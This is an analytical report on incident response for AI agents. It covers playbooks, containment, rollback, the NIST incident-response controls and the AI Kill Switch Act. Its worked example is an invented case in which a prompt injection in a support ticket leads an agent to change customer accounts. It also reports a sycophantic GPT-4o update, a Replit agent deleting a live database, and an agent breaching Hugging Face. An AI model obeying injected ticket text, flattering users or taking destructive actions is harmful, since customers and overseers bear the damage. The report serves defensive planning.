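The playbook cancels the email credential as well as the one for contact details, to prevent the email leak discussed in the tabletop exercise. The company's rules allow this because the engineer may withdraw any tool. Still, an agent that can't send replies is nearly offline, so the head of support should agree to the step in advance.

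Paging comes before the rollback so that a stuck rollback can't delay waking somebody. The list in step 6 goes back to Monday afternoon, when version 15 went live, because an attacker might have sent earlier tickets that each changed only two accounts and never set off the alert.

The conditions for reopening include two kinds of test. Fifty clean results are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, even if the 50 variants are typical of real attacks. The direct attempt at an unapproved change is stronger evidence, because the approval rule doesn't depend on how the model reads a ticket. The seven-day watch has a fixed end because Microsoft advises organisations to decide in advance when such a period may end.

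Most of this translates easily into CACAO. Steps 1 to 6 become actions with commands, the "if" lines become conditions or failure routes, and step 7 becomes a set of manual commands. However, CACAO has no field for the event that starts a playbook, so an alert rule in the company's monitoring software has to start it. An assessor who reads only the playbook won't see that rule, and without a working alert none of these steps will run.

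### Saving evidence and stopping the harm

Published advice appears to conflict on what to do first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends "forensic copies before containment", and its list of evidence to preserve includes the model's weights and the state of the database that the system searches. Microsoft advises "containment before investigation", which means stopping the harm while investigating in parallel.

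Each rule prevents a real loss. The Coalition itself suggests resetting a model's memory as one way to contain it, but that could erase the injected instructions that investigators need to see. But the agent also keeps working while someone makes copies. At the rate in the invented case, it would affect about 19 more accounts during a ten-minute copy and usually none during a two-second copy.

A playbook can satisfy both rules by copying only the data that is small and likely to disappear, then containing the incident whether or not the copy succeeded. The rest can be collected later because the company's ordinary logs will still be there, and suspending the session preserves whatever the quick copy missed. A company that hosts its own model can also copy the weights afterwards, since revoking a credential doesn't alter them.

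In CACAO, the author would give the copying step a limit of 2,000 milliseconds and make both its success route and its failure route lead to the quarantine. If the copy and the quarantine were parallel branches instead, a slow copy could still delay the quarantine, because OASIS Open allows software that can't run branches simultaneously to run them one after another.

A two-second delay won't always be acceptable. If an agent were sending hundreds of payments a second, the playbook should suspend it first and copy the suspended session afterwards. This is consistent with the purpose of the Coalition's rule, though not its wording, because under the framework teams should also contain incidents without destroying evidence.

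### What automation adds at each stage

For **detection**, automation can do the counting that somebody would otherwise have to do by hand, even at night. It can also save time once an alert arrives. Microsoft suggests that playbooks add details to an alert, such as whose identity the system used and how sensitive the data was, before an analyst decides what to do. Over the next 24 hours, software can search for related cases, which may number in the thousands. At the subscription company, it could search old tickets for reworded versions of the billing note. All of this depends on the logs containing the necessary information.

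Containment gains the most from automation, provided the playbook triggers reliably and without false alarms. Under Microsoft's readiness guidance, an organisation should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without first finding the cause. The subscription company could meet this target without automation, because its engineer can withdraw a tool by hand. On the night of the incident, it would have met the target and still lost all 40 accounts, because nobody could declare an incident before the customer phoned at 08:40. For a fast agent, a limit on harm is more useful than a time limit. The company could require containment before the agent changes a fifth account, then measure how often its playbook achieves that.

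Speed matters less for **rollback** once the dangerous tools are gone. Automation still helps because software restores the same version and runs the same checks each time, so the company can rehearse the procedure every week with little effort. This makes it easier to keep up the regular restoration tests that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. However, the script will restore an unsuitable version if someone saved one.

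Software can support **escalation** by paging someone, timing the wait and trying the next person. It can also assemble the facts, so that the lawyer's deputy would receive a list of affected customers and the emails that disclosed their details. In OASIS Open's scheme, a notification playbook must include composing the message, and should include identifying the audience and channel and delivering the message. The deputy still has to decide whether the law requires notice. A tabletop exercise can reveal that the company never appointed a deputy, which would leave the paging step with no number to call.

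### How experts rank playbooks

In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the whole field of AI security. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and refined the results at an expert workshop. Participants ranked possible projects separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness.

"Develop incident response frameworks and playbooks" came third for cost-effectiveness, behind a security resource hub and specifications for high-quality red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. It was not in the top ten for importance, where a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI came first. The participants seem to have regarded playbooks as a cheap improvement but expected larger gains from other measures.

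The ranking summarizes expert opinion, and Gekker and colleagues don't present it as a measurement of how well playbooks work. They also disclose that researchers at Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security audits to AI laboratories, helped design the interviews and the workshop. This is a reason for caution about red-teaming's second place in the ranking. It matters less for playbooks, which Gekker and colleagues don't list among the recommendations that match Irregular's business. Independent reviewers also knew of the conflicts when they examined the paper.

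The project's third place gives only limited support to the case for automation. Gekker and colleagues describe the project as coordinated frameworks and playbooks for responding to and reporting incidents, suited to the way AI supply chains work. A well-written manual procedure that a company shares with its model supplier would fit that description just as well as a script that revokes credentials in two seconds.

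## The case for counting automation under the existing requirement

Suppose an assessor finds the record of the subscription company's tabletop exercise and a log of 20 trials in which its playbook stopped the support agent. The standard she is applying requires the company to test its incident response but doesn't mention playbooks. She could ignore the log, count it as evidence that the company meets the existing requirement, or decide that the standard has a gap and press for a separate control on automated response.

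An assessor who ignores the log loses her only measurement of whether the off switch works. The best reason to ignore it anyway is to keep the assessment simple and fair to small firms. Every company then has to show the same thing, and one with a single platform engineer doesn't look worse than one with a whole security department. Giving credit for playbooks can also turn them into an expectation, because once most suppliers have one, customers will ask why the others don't.

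Crediting the log gives a more accurate picture and adds no requirement for a company without a playbook. However, it is hard to decide what a successful trial is evidence of. Twenty trials that end in a clean stop may reassure the assessor about the company in general, even though they don't show whether anyone can reach the lawyer.

The argument for a separate control is that it would ensure a shutdown mechanism exists. If companies may choose how to test their response, some will choose tests that leave out shutdown. A supporter quoted in *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that no law guarantees that the largest AI developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control.

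Counting automation under the existing requirement seems the best of these options for most organisations, but it needs a rule about what the automation counts towards. It also has to deal with agents that act too fast for anyone to stop by hand.

### What NIST requires

The main precedent is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, uses the catalogue to set requirements for providers in several classes. FedRAMP's *Incident Response (IR)* reproduces all 40 controls and enhancements on the subject and marks the classes that need each one. These are the ones that matter most here:

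| Control or enhancement | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-3: test the incident response capability | No | Yes | Yes |
| IR-3(1): test it using automated mechanisms | No | No | No |
| IR-4: have an incident handling capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IR-4(1): support incident handling with automated mechanisms | No | Yes | Yes |
| IR-4(2): include chosen kinds of reconfiguration in the response | No | No | Yes |
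| IR-4(5): be able to disable the system automatically | No | No | No |

NIST's own baselines, its sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, follow the same pattern except for IR-4(2), which Open Security Architecture's *IR-04 Incident Handling* shows in none of them.

Under IR-3, the organisation chooses its tests and how often to run them, so either a tabletop exercise or a weekly trial of a playbook would meet the requirement. NIST mentions tabletops only in its discussion of the control, which is not binding. According to *IR*, an online copy of the text that NIST adds at the moderate level, the discussion lists checklists, walk-throughs or tabletop exercises, and simulations. A company could therefore meet IR-3 by working through a checklist, which is less than supporters of the tabletop want. Class B providers don't have to test at all, although they must have an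 incident-handling capability that includes containment and recovery.

An assessor can credit automation without any change to NIST's text if the company names its playbook trials as one of its chosen tests. But the company then has to keep running them, because IR-3 requires an organisation to run the tests it has named.

None of the nine main controls in the family mentions automation. Seven enhancements do, and Class B providers need none of them. Automation therefore looks like an extra, although NIST requires IR-4(1) at the moderate and high levels. NIST's examples for IR-4(1) are online systems for managing incidents and tools for collecting live data, capturing network traffic and doing forensic analysis, none of which contains an incident. A company with a good ticketing system would probably qualify, so an assessor who learns that a supplier meets IR-4(1) knows very little about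 whether software could stop the supplier's AI agent.

IR-4(5) is the closest control in the family to a kill switch. Under it, an organisation can set a system to disable itself when it detects chosen security violations. Neither NIST nor FedRAMP requires this control at any level.

The online copy also lists what assessors may examine. For IR-3, the list covers documents, such as test plans and results, and the people responsible for testing. For IR-4(1), it also includes configuration settings, audit records and the automated mechanisms. An assessor who credits a playbook under IR-3 should use the IR-4(1) list, because a company's own summary of its trials is weaker evidence than the raw log and a trial the assessor has watched.

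Canada's government has a similar catalogue, ITSG-33, which includes advice on choosing controls. Its note on IR-4(1), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *IR-4(1) Incident Handling*, acknowledges that automation has "obvious benefits" but states that "in most cases the use of manual mechanisms will suffice". This supports crediting automation without requiring it. However, the note is about incident handling in general, and an agent that changes an account every half minute could easily fall outside "most cases". For an assistant that only answers questions about opening hours, someone who can log in and respond manually is probably enough.

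### State laws and the AI Kill Switch Act

California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models (the most powerful AI models). Neither law requires a shutdown mechanism, so neither is a precedent for a separate control.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). One is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", which a developer could cover with a list of people to phone.

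New York's law, the State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has almost the same list. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which gives them less room to be vague, but they still choose the method. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

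Both laws require a developer to do what it promises in its own framework, such as having software cut off a misbehaving model within a minute. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to follow the framework and up to $3 million for each later one. This gives developers a reason to promise less than they can do, much as a company might prefer not to name playbook trials among its tests under IR-3. If an assessor can credit automation that a company has shown but not promised, the company has less reason to keep quiet about it.

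The real example of a separate requirement is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is still only a bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the current Congress. The bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system they offer to others, if training that system used more than $100 million of computing.

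Lieu's draft of 13 July would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require these companies to keep a "technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version. None of this has to be automatic, and a company could comply with a manual switch. The bill is therefore a precedent for requiring shutdown, but not automation.

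The draft also offers less certainty than its supporters suggest. It doesn't require companies to test the switch in advance. The department would verify a shutdown by audit or inspection, but only after ordering it and being told by the company that it had complied. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore discover during an emergency that its switch doesn't work and repair it three weeks later without violating the requirement to have one.

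A separate requirement also depends heavily on its definitions. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill may well not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing.

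A shutdown duty still makes sense for the few companies whose systems could do harm on a national scale. Congress could require those companies to have a shutdown switch and test it regularly, and leave it to assessors to credit automation at all other companies.

### Design, operation and change

Auditors routinely assess the design and operation of a control, such as a playbook, separately. Its design is suitable if it would do its job when carried out as written, and it operates effectively if people or software actually carry it out that way. *Response to Consultation*, which Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends that published case studies of AI in finance show evidence of both. AIUC runs a certification standard for AI agents and discloses a commercial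 interest in outside assurance.

Reading the support agent's playbook checks its design. An assessor can see which credentials the playbook cancels and in what order its steps run, but needs a trial to confirm that the credentials stop working. The tabletop exercise mostly checks the design of people's roles, and the unannounced phone call to the lawyer's deputy was a small check on operation.

AIUC also wants staff to be able to pause an agent, revoke its access or move it to a safe state, and wants someone to test that this works. The Kill Switch Act has no such test. AIUC's own standard treats response and prevention differently. Three of its requirements call for written failure plans with named owners, while another calls for outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. Good results in those tests are evidence that the agent is hard to misuse, but not that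 the company could stop it.

Financial auditing offers a model for reusing evidence. In *AS 2201*, the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, tells auditors to design their tests of a company's controls to support both an opinion on the controls and the audit of the accounts, with sufficient evidence for each. By the same reasoning, one playbook trial can support claims about both detection and containment, provided the log contains the time of the alert and the number of accounts changed.

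Under the same standard, strong evidence about controls ordinarily lets an auditor do less work elsewhere. This suggests giving automation modest credit. An assessor who has seen good trials of containment could let the company spend less of its next tabletop on the off switch and more on who may notify customers. This would save some time for a company with a playbook without leaving one that lacks a playbook worse off. The comparison with accounting is limited, because a payment control may operate thousands of times a year and leave a record each time, while most companies rarely have to respond to a serious AI incident. Nearly all the evidence about their response therefore has to come from trials.

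Trials also go out of date when the system changes. AIUC lists changes that should prompt an organisation to reassess an AI system, including changes to the model, prompts, tools, credentials, approval thresholds and delegation between agents. Version 15 of the support agent removed an approval step, a change that would have been on the list. AIUC generally prefers to reassess only what a change affects, if the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected. A small company could then repeat one trial instead of all of them.

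### A rule for giving credit

The following rule is a proposal that neither NIST nor AIUC has published. If an organisation would fail to meet the control without the automation, it relies on the automation and has to test it. Otherwise, the automation is supplementary, and successful trials may raise confidence only in the claims they tested.

Whether a playbook is supplementary or relied on depends largely on how the organisation words the control. If the subscription company has to withdraw a tool within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, the playbook is supplementary, because the engineer can meet that limit by hand. If the company has to stop the agent before a fifth account changes, the engineer has only about a minute after the alert, so the company relies on the same playbook.

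This creates a loophole, because NIST leaves many details to the organisation, and a company that doesn't want to test its playbook could write a control loose enough to meet by hand. The assessor should therefore ask about the time limit before the automation. AIUC suggests tracking how quickly an agent can carry out transactions, how many records it can reach, and how long the organisation would need to detect, contain and reverse a mistake. If the agent can do unacceptable damage in ten minutes, a 60-minute limit is too long, even if the company's engineer can meet it.

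A small firm can satisfy the rule without buying automation by giving the agent less authority. Under version 14, staff approved every change of contact details, so a slow human response was much less dangerous. The company created the need for fast containment by removing that approval step, so it seems fair to ask a company that wants a fast agent to show that it can stop it.

The rule gives the wrong result if an assessor removes one piece of automation at a time. Suppose the company also sets its account system to refuse a fifth change from the same ticket. The playbook and the refusal can each protect the fifth account without the other, so both look supplementary. The company would then have to test neither, even though it would fail the control if both broke. To avoid this, the assessor has to remove all the automation together. The company can then say which part it relies on and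 test that part, while the other gets credit as a backup. The refusal is probably the better one to rely on, because it doesn't have to act faster than the agent.

Another weakness is that the claim "the engineer could do it by hand" may be untrue in practice. If the script has restored every configuration for two years, the engineer may have forgotten how or may no longer have the right access. The company should have to show that the manual method works with the script switched off. This takes an hour or two, and without it the assessor has only the company's word that the automation is supplementary.

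She also needs to apply the rule to each claim separately, because a single verdict on the playbook would be wrong about either the alert or the script. The company relies on the alert, since without it a customer would find the problem in the morning, but it doesn't rely on the script that restores version 14.

A script that can cancel credentials can cancel the wrong ones, even if it is supplementary and the company seeks no credit for it. The company should therefore have to show, under its ordinary rules for changing live systems, that any such script is safe to leave switched on. That requirement is separate from whether the script helps to meet the incident response control.

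### An evidence record for the support agent

Suppose by January 2027 the subscription company has finished its alert and playbook, and relies on the playbook alone to stop the agent quickly. The engineer runs 20 trials on a copy of the live system, triggering the tool calls directly. In February the company releases version 16, which splits long tickets between two sessions of the agent, and he runs one more trial. This time eight accounts change before the agent stops.

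The playbook had suspended the first session and cancelled the credentials. But the second session had a temporary pass, issued before the cancellation, that stayed valid for three more minutes. The playbook's check found nothing wrong because it tested only the cancelled credentials.

| Claim | Without the automation | Evidence in January | After the February trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert goes off within a minute of the third change from one ticket | Not met | Alert on time in 20 of 20 trials | Met; alert on time again |
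| The agent stops before changing a fifth account | Not met | Stopped after three or four accounts in 20 of 20 trials | Not met |
| The engineer can withdraw a tool within 60 minutes of declaring an incident | Met | Done by hand in 9 minutes | Met, but he should repeat it on version 16 |
| Staff can restore an approved configuration within 60 minutes | Met | 25 minutes by hand; under 3 minutes by script in 20 of 20 trials | Met; script took 3 minutes |
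| The company can reach someone who may decide on notice to customers | Met | Deputy answered a call at 22:00 in November; trials paged only a test phone | No change |

The company relies on automation for the first two claims and has to keep testing it. It would pass on the other three without any automation, and the trials add only a little evidence for them. The trials show that the script restores a configuration faster than the engineer does and that a page goes out, but not whether the page wakes the deputy.

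Someone summarising this record could count the same trial more than once. Each of the 20 trials in January appears as a success for the alert, the containment and the restoration, so a manager might report "60 successful tests of incident response". With 20 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Counting them as 60 would lower that limit to about 5%, making the company appear almost three times as reliable without another trial. Even 14% is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the trials vary as much as real incidents do, and these were nearly identical.

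A tabletop exercise can also lead to double counting. If the facilitator tells the players that software has withdrawn the tool, and the report then lists containment as effective, that finding rests entirely on the playbook. An assessor who adds it to the trial results counts the playbook twice. She can avoid this by tracing each claim to the occasion when someone saw the claimed event happen, and counting that occasion once for that claim.

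The company has run only one containment trial on its current system, version 16, and that trial, in February, failed. It also shouldn't be counted as one failure in 21, a success rate of about 95%, because the January trials tested an agent with one session and version 16 has two. The January results for the alert still count if the company can show that version 16 didn't change the logs the alert depends on.

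Because the company relies on the playbook for containment, the failure means the company doesn't meet the control. It could bring back staff approval for changes to contact details while the engineer makes the playbook suspend every session and revoke temporary passes. The agent then couldn't change five accounts on its own, and the company would no longer rely on the playbook. Once the engineer has repeated the trials successfully on version 16, the company can drop the approval step again.

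If the playbook had been supplementary, the company would have lost only the extra credit for speed. But the assessor would still have needed to check what the playbook shares with the manual method. The engineer withdraws a tool by cancelling the same credentials, so the temporary pass would keep working after he cancelled them too. Three minutes would not matter under a 60-minute limit. If the pass had lasted all day, however, the manual method would also have failed, and the failed trial of an optional script would have revealed a failure in the control itself.

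A company that loses credit after a failed trial has some reason to run fewer trials, or to show the assessor only the good ones. The assessor should ask for the log of every trial, including those stopped halfway, and check that no trial numbers are missing. A fault that the company found, repaired and retested should count in its favour, as with gaps found in a tabletop. The February trial led to a few weeks of slower support, but it let the company find the second session before a customer did.

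## Do exercises and written plans predict performance in a real incident?

The case for requiring a tabletop exercise depends on two claims: that rehearsal makes people better at responding, and that an assessor can judge from an exercise, or from the written plan behind it, how an organisation would do in a real incident. Either could be true without the other. The subscription company's staff might learn a great deal from their tabletop even if an assessor could learn very little from the record about how they would handle the next attack at two in the morning.

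Checking whether exercises or written plans predict performance requires watching people respond, because participants' own ratings show only how confident they feel. *How Ready is Your Ready?* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022) cites medical studies in which simulated rehearsals with playbooks left participants confident that the lessons would carry over to real emergencies.

### What staff wrote when asked for a playbook

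Stevens and colleagues measured performance at two American organisations that protect valuable trade secrets and had never used playbooks. One manages networks with 600 user accounts, and the other writes secure software. The incidents were ordinary attacks on passwords, so the results apply to AI incidents only by analogy. They may well overstate how well staff would handle an AI incident, since staff understand password attacks much better than they understand a misbehaving AI agent.

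Twelve employees attended half-hour introductions to two frameworks for designing playbooks, NIST's 2012 incident guide (since replaced) and Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD). The NIST guide leads to detailed text about preparing, detecting and recovering. IACD leads to a flowchart of the steps people should take and the steps software should run. Each employee then wrote two playbooks for their own organisation, one with each framework. One playbook dealt with an attacker who repeatedly guesses passwords, the other with an attacker who logs in with a valid password. Participants took 33 minutes on average with IACD and 42 with the NIST guide.

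Three outside experts, all senior security managers, judged 11 of the 24 playbooks too thin for real use. They also rated how likely each playbook was to deal adequately with its scenario, and the average was 2.7 out of 5 for IACD and 3.0 for NIST. The playbook writers' experience made no meaningful difference to the scores. These scores are rough because 14 of the playbooks had only one reviewer.

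Most of the faults were omissions. The 12 lowest-scoring playbooks all lacked essential information about whom to contact, a gap that a tabletop exercise should reveal quickly. Seven playbooks left out necessary steps, such as checking whether an alert was a false alarm, and seven contained instructions vague enough to delay a response. One had its steps in the wrong order and had no step for finding the cause of the attack.

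Ten of the 12 participants thought the trigger, the event that tells staff to start the playbook, was the most important part of the IACD design, but all 12 described their trigger in five words or fewer. Eight thought identifying legal and regulatory requirements mattered least, often because it was somebody else's job. That attitude would be a problem in the support-agent case, where the company has to work out quickly whether it must notify 40 customers.

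### What happened in three surprise exercises

The researchers then put two of the highest-scoring playbooks into use at the network organisation. Its most experienced defender found them too abstract to guide the technical work, but he knew enough to fill the gaps. After three weeks of purchasing and approvals, he built an alert dashboard in an hour. The organisation could now watch for both attacks in real time, which it had never been able to do before, so writing the plans had already led to better detection equipment.

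Each technician received a half-hour orientation. Between December 2019 and March 2020, an insider working with the researchers staged three attacks on the live network without warning. Staff who noticed an attack learned immediately that it was an exercise, then continued investigating. Stevens and colleagues counted a response as successful if it took less than 140 minutes, based on a security company's estimate of how long many attackers need to extend their access. The staged attacks were closer to what NIST calls a functional exercise than to a tabletop, although the staff worked on live systems.

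| Staged attack | Experienced staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|
| December: password guessing | Two people noticed in 10 and 12 minutes, and each finished within an hour of noticing | One person noticed after 14 days and reported the cause four hours later |
| January: misuse of a valid login | One person finished in 65 minutes | The same person had not noticed after 11 days, when the researchers stopped |
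| March: misuse of a valid login | Nobody available | The same person and a new recruit noticed in 3 and 5 minutes, and finished in 90 and 104 |

The quality of the playbook on paper was a poor guide to performance. Everyone had the same playbook, which experts had rated highly, but one person finished in about an hour and another took two weeks. In December, the alert appeared on the junior technician's dashboard at least 19 times before the technician recognised it. The experienced staff mostly credited their past work, and one said that after a certain point, looking at the playbook "just slowed me down".

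An assessor who has read a good plan still needs to know who will use it. At the subscription company, the relief engineer missed the November tabletop and could easily be on call during the next incident.

A tabletop exercise before the December attack would probably not have revealed the junior technician's problem, because the facilitator would have announced the alert and the technician could have read the next steps from the binder. In the live exercise, nobody pointed out the alert, so the technician never got to those steps.

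After the January failure, the staff rewrote both playbooks with click-by-click instructions, summaries and a table of contents. They also walked through both scenarios in a tabletop exercise and found the communication instructions still too vague, so they wrote short guides to who needs which information at each step. Managers encouraged junior technicians to ask senior colleagues for help. A month later, the researchers staged the March attack, and both junior technicians handled it in time.

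This is evidence that preparation can help, because it rests on observed behaviour and the improvement was very large. It is much weaker evidence for the tabletop itself, because the organisation made several changes at once and the study had no comparison group that went without the tabletop. The returning technician had also seen the same kind of attack in January and admitted afterwards that they hadn't expected a second test, so a third test in March would have been less of a surprise. The recruit had joined only two weeks before and still succeeded, so familiarity with the earlier attacks can't be the whole explanation, but nobody had tested a new recruit on the old playbooks. Only five people took part in this half of the study, and Stevens and colleagues don't generalise from it.

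A year later, the organisation had written seven more playbooks and was using them in monthly training. It had run no further incident exercises, because its staff were too busy.

### How many organisations rehearse

Sygnia's *73% of CISOs Unprepared for the Next Big Cyber Attack* (2026) describes a survey of more than 600 senior security decision-makers. In it, 99% had a formal incident response plan, but 73% said their organisation would not be fully ready for a significant attack the next day. The 73% is weak evidence that organisations are unprepared, because Sygnia sells incident response services and "fully ready" is a demanding standard. But if nearly every organisation has a plan, as the 99% suggests, an assessor can't use the existence of one to tell a strong organisation from a weak one.

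Exercises on AI incidents are much rarer. The best-known figures come from the 2026 *State of Cybersecurity* survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, governance and security. The survey covered more than 1,800 cybersecurity professionals (ISACA, *What's the state of cybersecurity in the coming year?*). *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations have run no AI incident response exercises, 30% have not begun to address their response to AI incidents, and 3% have mature, formal runbooks for them, which are much the same as playbooks.

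*Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the 71% comes from 494 European respondents, and that 64% of respondents worldwide had "conducted no AI-related incident exercises". That implies about 61% outside Europe. The 3% and 30% are probably European too, because Mascellino's figures for involvement in AI policy and implementation match the European results, not the worldwide ones.

Worldwide, 8% of respondents said their organisation runs AI exercises regularly, 17% said it includes AI incidents in broader exercises, and 16% said it plans to start. With the 64% who reported no exercise, these add up to 105%, so some of the categories must overlap. Those who plan to start are presumably among the 64%. Some of the 17% may be too, if they took the question to mean exercises devoted to AI, so the share of organisations that have never discussed an AI incident in any exercise could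 be lower than 64%.

All these figures measure activity, not effectiveness. A company counts as having run an exercise whether it held one easy discussion or cut off a live agent and timed how long that took. The topics of the exercises also matter, because a company could rehearse its response to a convincing fake email from its chief executive without learning whether it can stop its own AI support agent. Hinton reports that 24% of AI-related exercises covered sensitive data exposed through AI systems, 23% covered phishing, fraud or social engineering carried out with AI, and 21% covered misuse of generative AI by employees or other insiders.

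The junior technician's difficulties may be common. In the same ISACA survey, 47% of respondents named incident response as the largest skills gap among recent graduates, according to Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026).

In a separate ISACA (2026) poll of more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, security and related fields, 56% did not know how long their organisation would need to halt an AI system. According to a later ISACA (2026) article on the same poll, 12% had a documented shutdown process that they test regularly. The poll's press release on Business Wire gives 43% as the share with high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. These answers don't contradict each other, because explaining an incident is a different job from stopping one.

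Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026) asked 8,000 security practitioners what would have made the biggest difference in their last incident. Six in ten named something in their organisation that had slowed them down, such as disconnected teams, fragmented data or gaps in skills. This partly supports the argument that responses stall because of people rather than equipment. A tabletop exercise can bring disconnected teams together, but it can't join up fragmented logs or teach an engineer to use an unfamiliar dashboard. The answers also rely on memory, and people may remember a frustrating argument with another department more vividly than a missing log entry.

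### Exercises that are too easy to pass

To address the worry that organisations will choose easy scenarios, supporters of tabletop exercises suggest that facilitators introduce surprise information, outsiders run the session, and the organisation track its fixes until they are complete. The evidence is better for some of these safeguards than for others.

The study by Stevens and colleagues gives some support for using surprise in exercises. Over nine weeks of discussion, the two organisations' leaders helped choose familiar attacks that they believed their staff should be able to handle quickly. The junior technician still failed twice. The exercise was hard because nobody announced that it had begun. An unexpected update in a tabletop is a milder surprise, because the players are already sitting together with the plan open. The study therefore supports unannounced starts more than surprise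 updates during a discussion. The subscription company's 22:00 call to the lawyer's deputy was also unannounced and took only a few minutes.

The case for outside facilitators is mostly common sense. People who don't work for the company have less reason to protect it from embarrassment. Outside researchers arranged the three staged attacks but didn't compare them with attacks the organisation had designed itself. In a talk reported by ISC2, a professional body for security staff, the adviser Matt Stamper instead recommended that organisations run regular, simple tabletops themselves and avoid unnecessary spending on external exercise-setters.

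That advice works well for practice, because a small company will hold more exercises if they are cheap. It is less suitable for an assessment, because the company would be writing the test it is judged on. As a compromise, the assessor could let the company run the session but add one or two updates that the players haven't seen. For the support agent, she might announce that the person who normally restores configurations left last month.

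Tracking fixes has the strongest support of the three, provided the organisation also repeats the test. Staff at the network organisation found faults, changed their playbooks and working practices, and then did far better in March. Without the March attack, nobody would have known whether a junior technician could now recognise the alert.

### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could settle both claims with one experiment. They would recruit about 175 companies that run AI agents and randomly assign them to three groups. Each company in the first group would hold a tabletop exercise, each in the second would spend the same number of staff hours on a functional exercise, and each in the third would only review its written plans. Assessors would score every plan beforehand. After the exercises, they would score each team's performance and ask the players how ready they felt.

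Three months later, the researchers would stage an unannounced incident at each company, using a copy of the live system and a scenario nobody had rehearsed. Observers who didn't know which group a company was in would record how long it took to notice the problem, how much harm the agent did before somebody stopped it, whether the restored version worked, and how long it took to reach someone with authority to notify customers.

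Comparing the groups would show whether a tabletop improves the response, and whether spending the same hours on a functional exercise would improve it more. Researchers could also compare the earlier scores with the later results to see whether an assessor can predict performance from a plan, a discussion or the players' confidence. If half the companies that only reviewed their plans contained the incident in time, a study with 58 companies in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to three-quarters in another group. Detecting a smaller benefit would take many more companies.

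Such a study would be hard to arrange. Stevens and colleagues spent a year on legal approvals and agreements with two organisations, and halfway through, one organisation's lawyers still withdrew permission to change its monitoring.

Insurers could get a less certain answer with much less effort. Hinton notes that insurers already ask applicants about response plans, playbooks and how often they hold tabletops. They also see the claims that follow, so they could check whether companies that hold exercises more often have smaller losses. Well-run companies probably hold more exercises and also have fewer losses for other reasons, which would make the benefit look larger than it is. Insurers would also need to ask whether a company has rehearsed an AI incident, because it can truthfully say it has a tested response plan without ever having done so.

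## Do automated containment and rollback work when they are triggered?

Companies seldom publish how often their automated responses succeed. Most of the public evidence comes from the reports they publish after large failures, often with times to the minute. These reports can show how automation fails but not how often, because companies rarely write up cases where an off switch worked as intended.

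Four incidents from 2025 help answer this question. Two involved AI: OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, and a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The other two were outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare that did not involve AI. They show only what can go wrong inside software that is supposed to keep a service running.

### Two AI incidents in which rollback worked

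OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use over the next two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

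OpenAI's rollback worked, but the faulty version had been live for about four days before the rollback began. An automatic trigger would have needed a measure of sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Users in a small trial liked the update, and one suspected cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Software that rolled back whenever ratings fell would therefore probably have left the update in place.

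A system test for sycophancy could have found the fault before release, and OpenAI says it is adding one. A tabletop exercise would not have revealed that the model flattered people, but it might have improved the decision to launch. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to good test results and now considers that a mistake. Managers could rehearse that choice with an invented example. They could also have learned from a timed practice rollback that a real one would take about a day.

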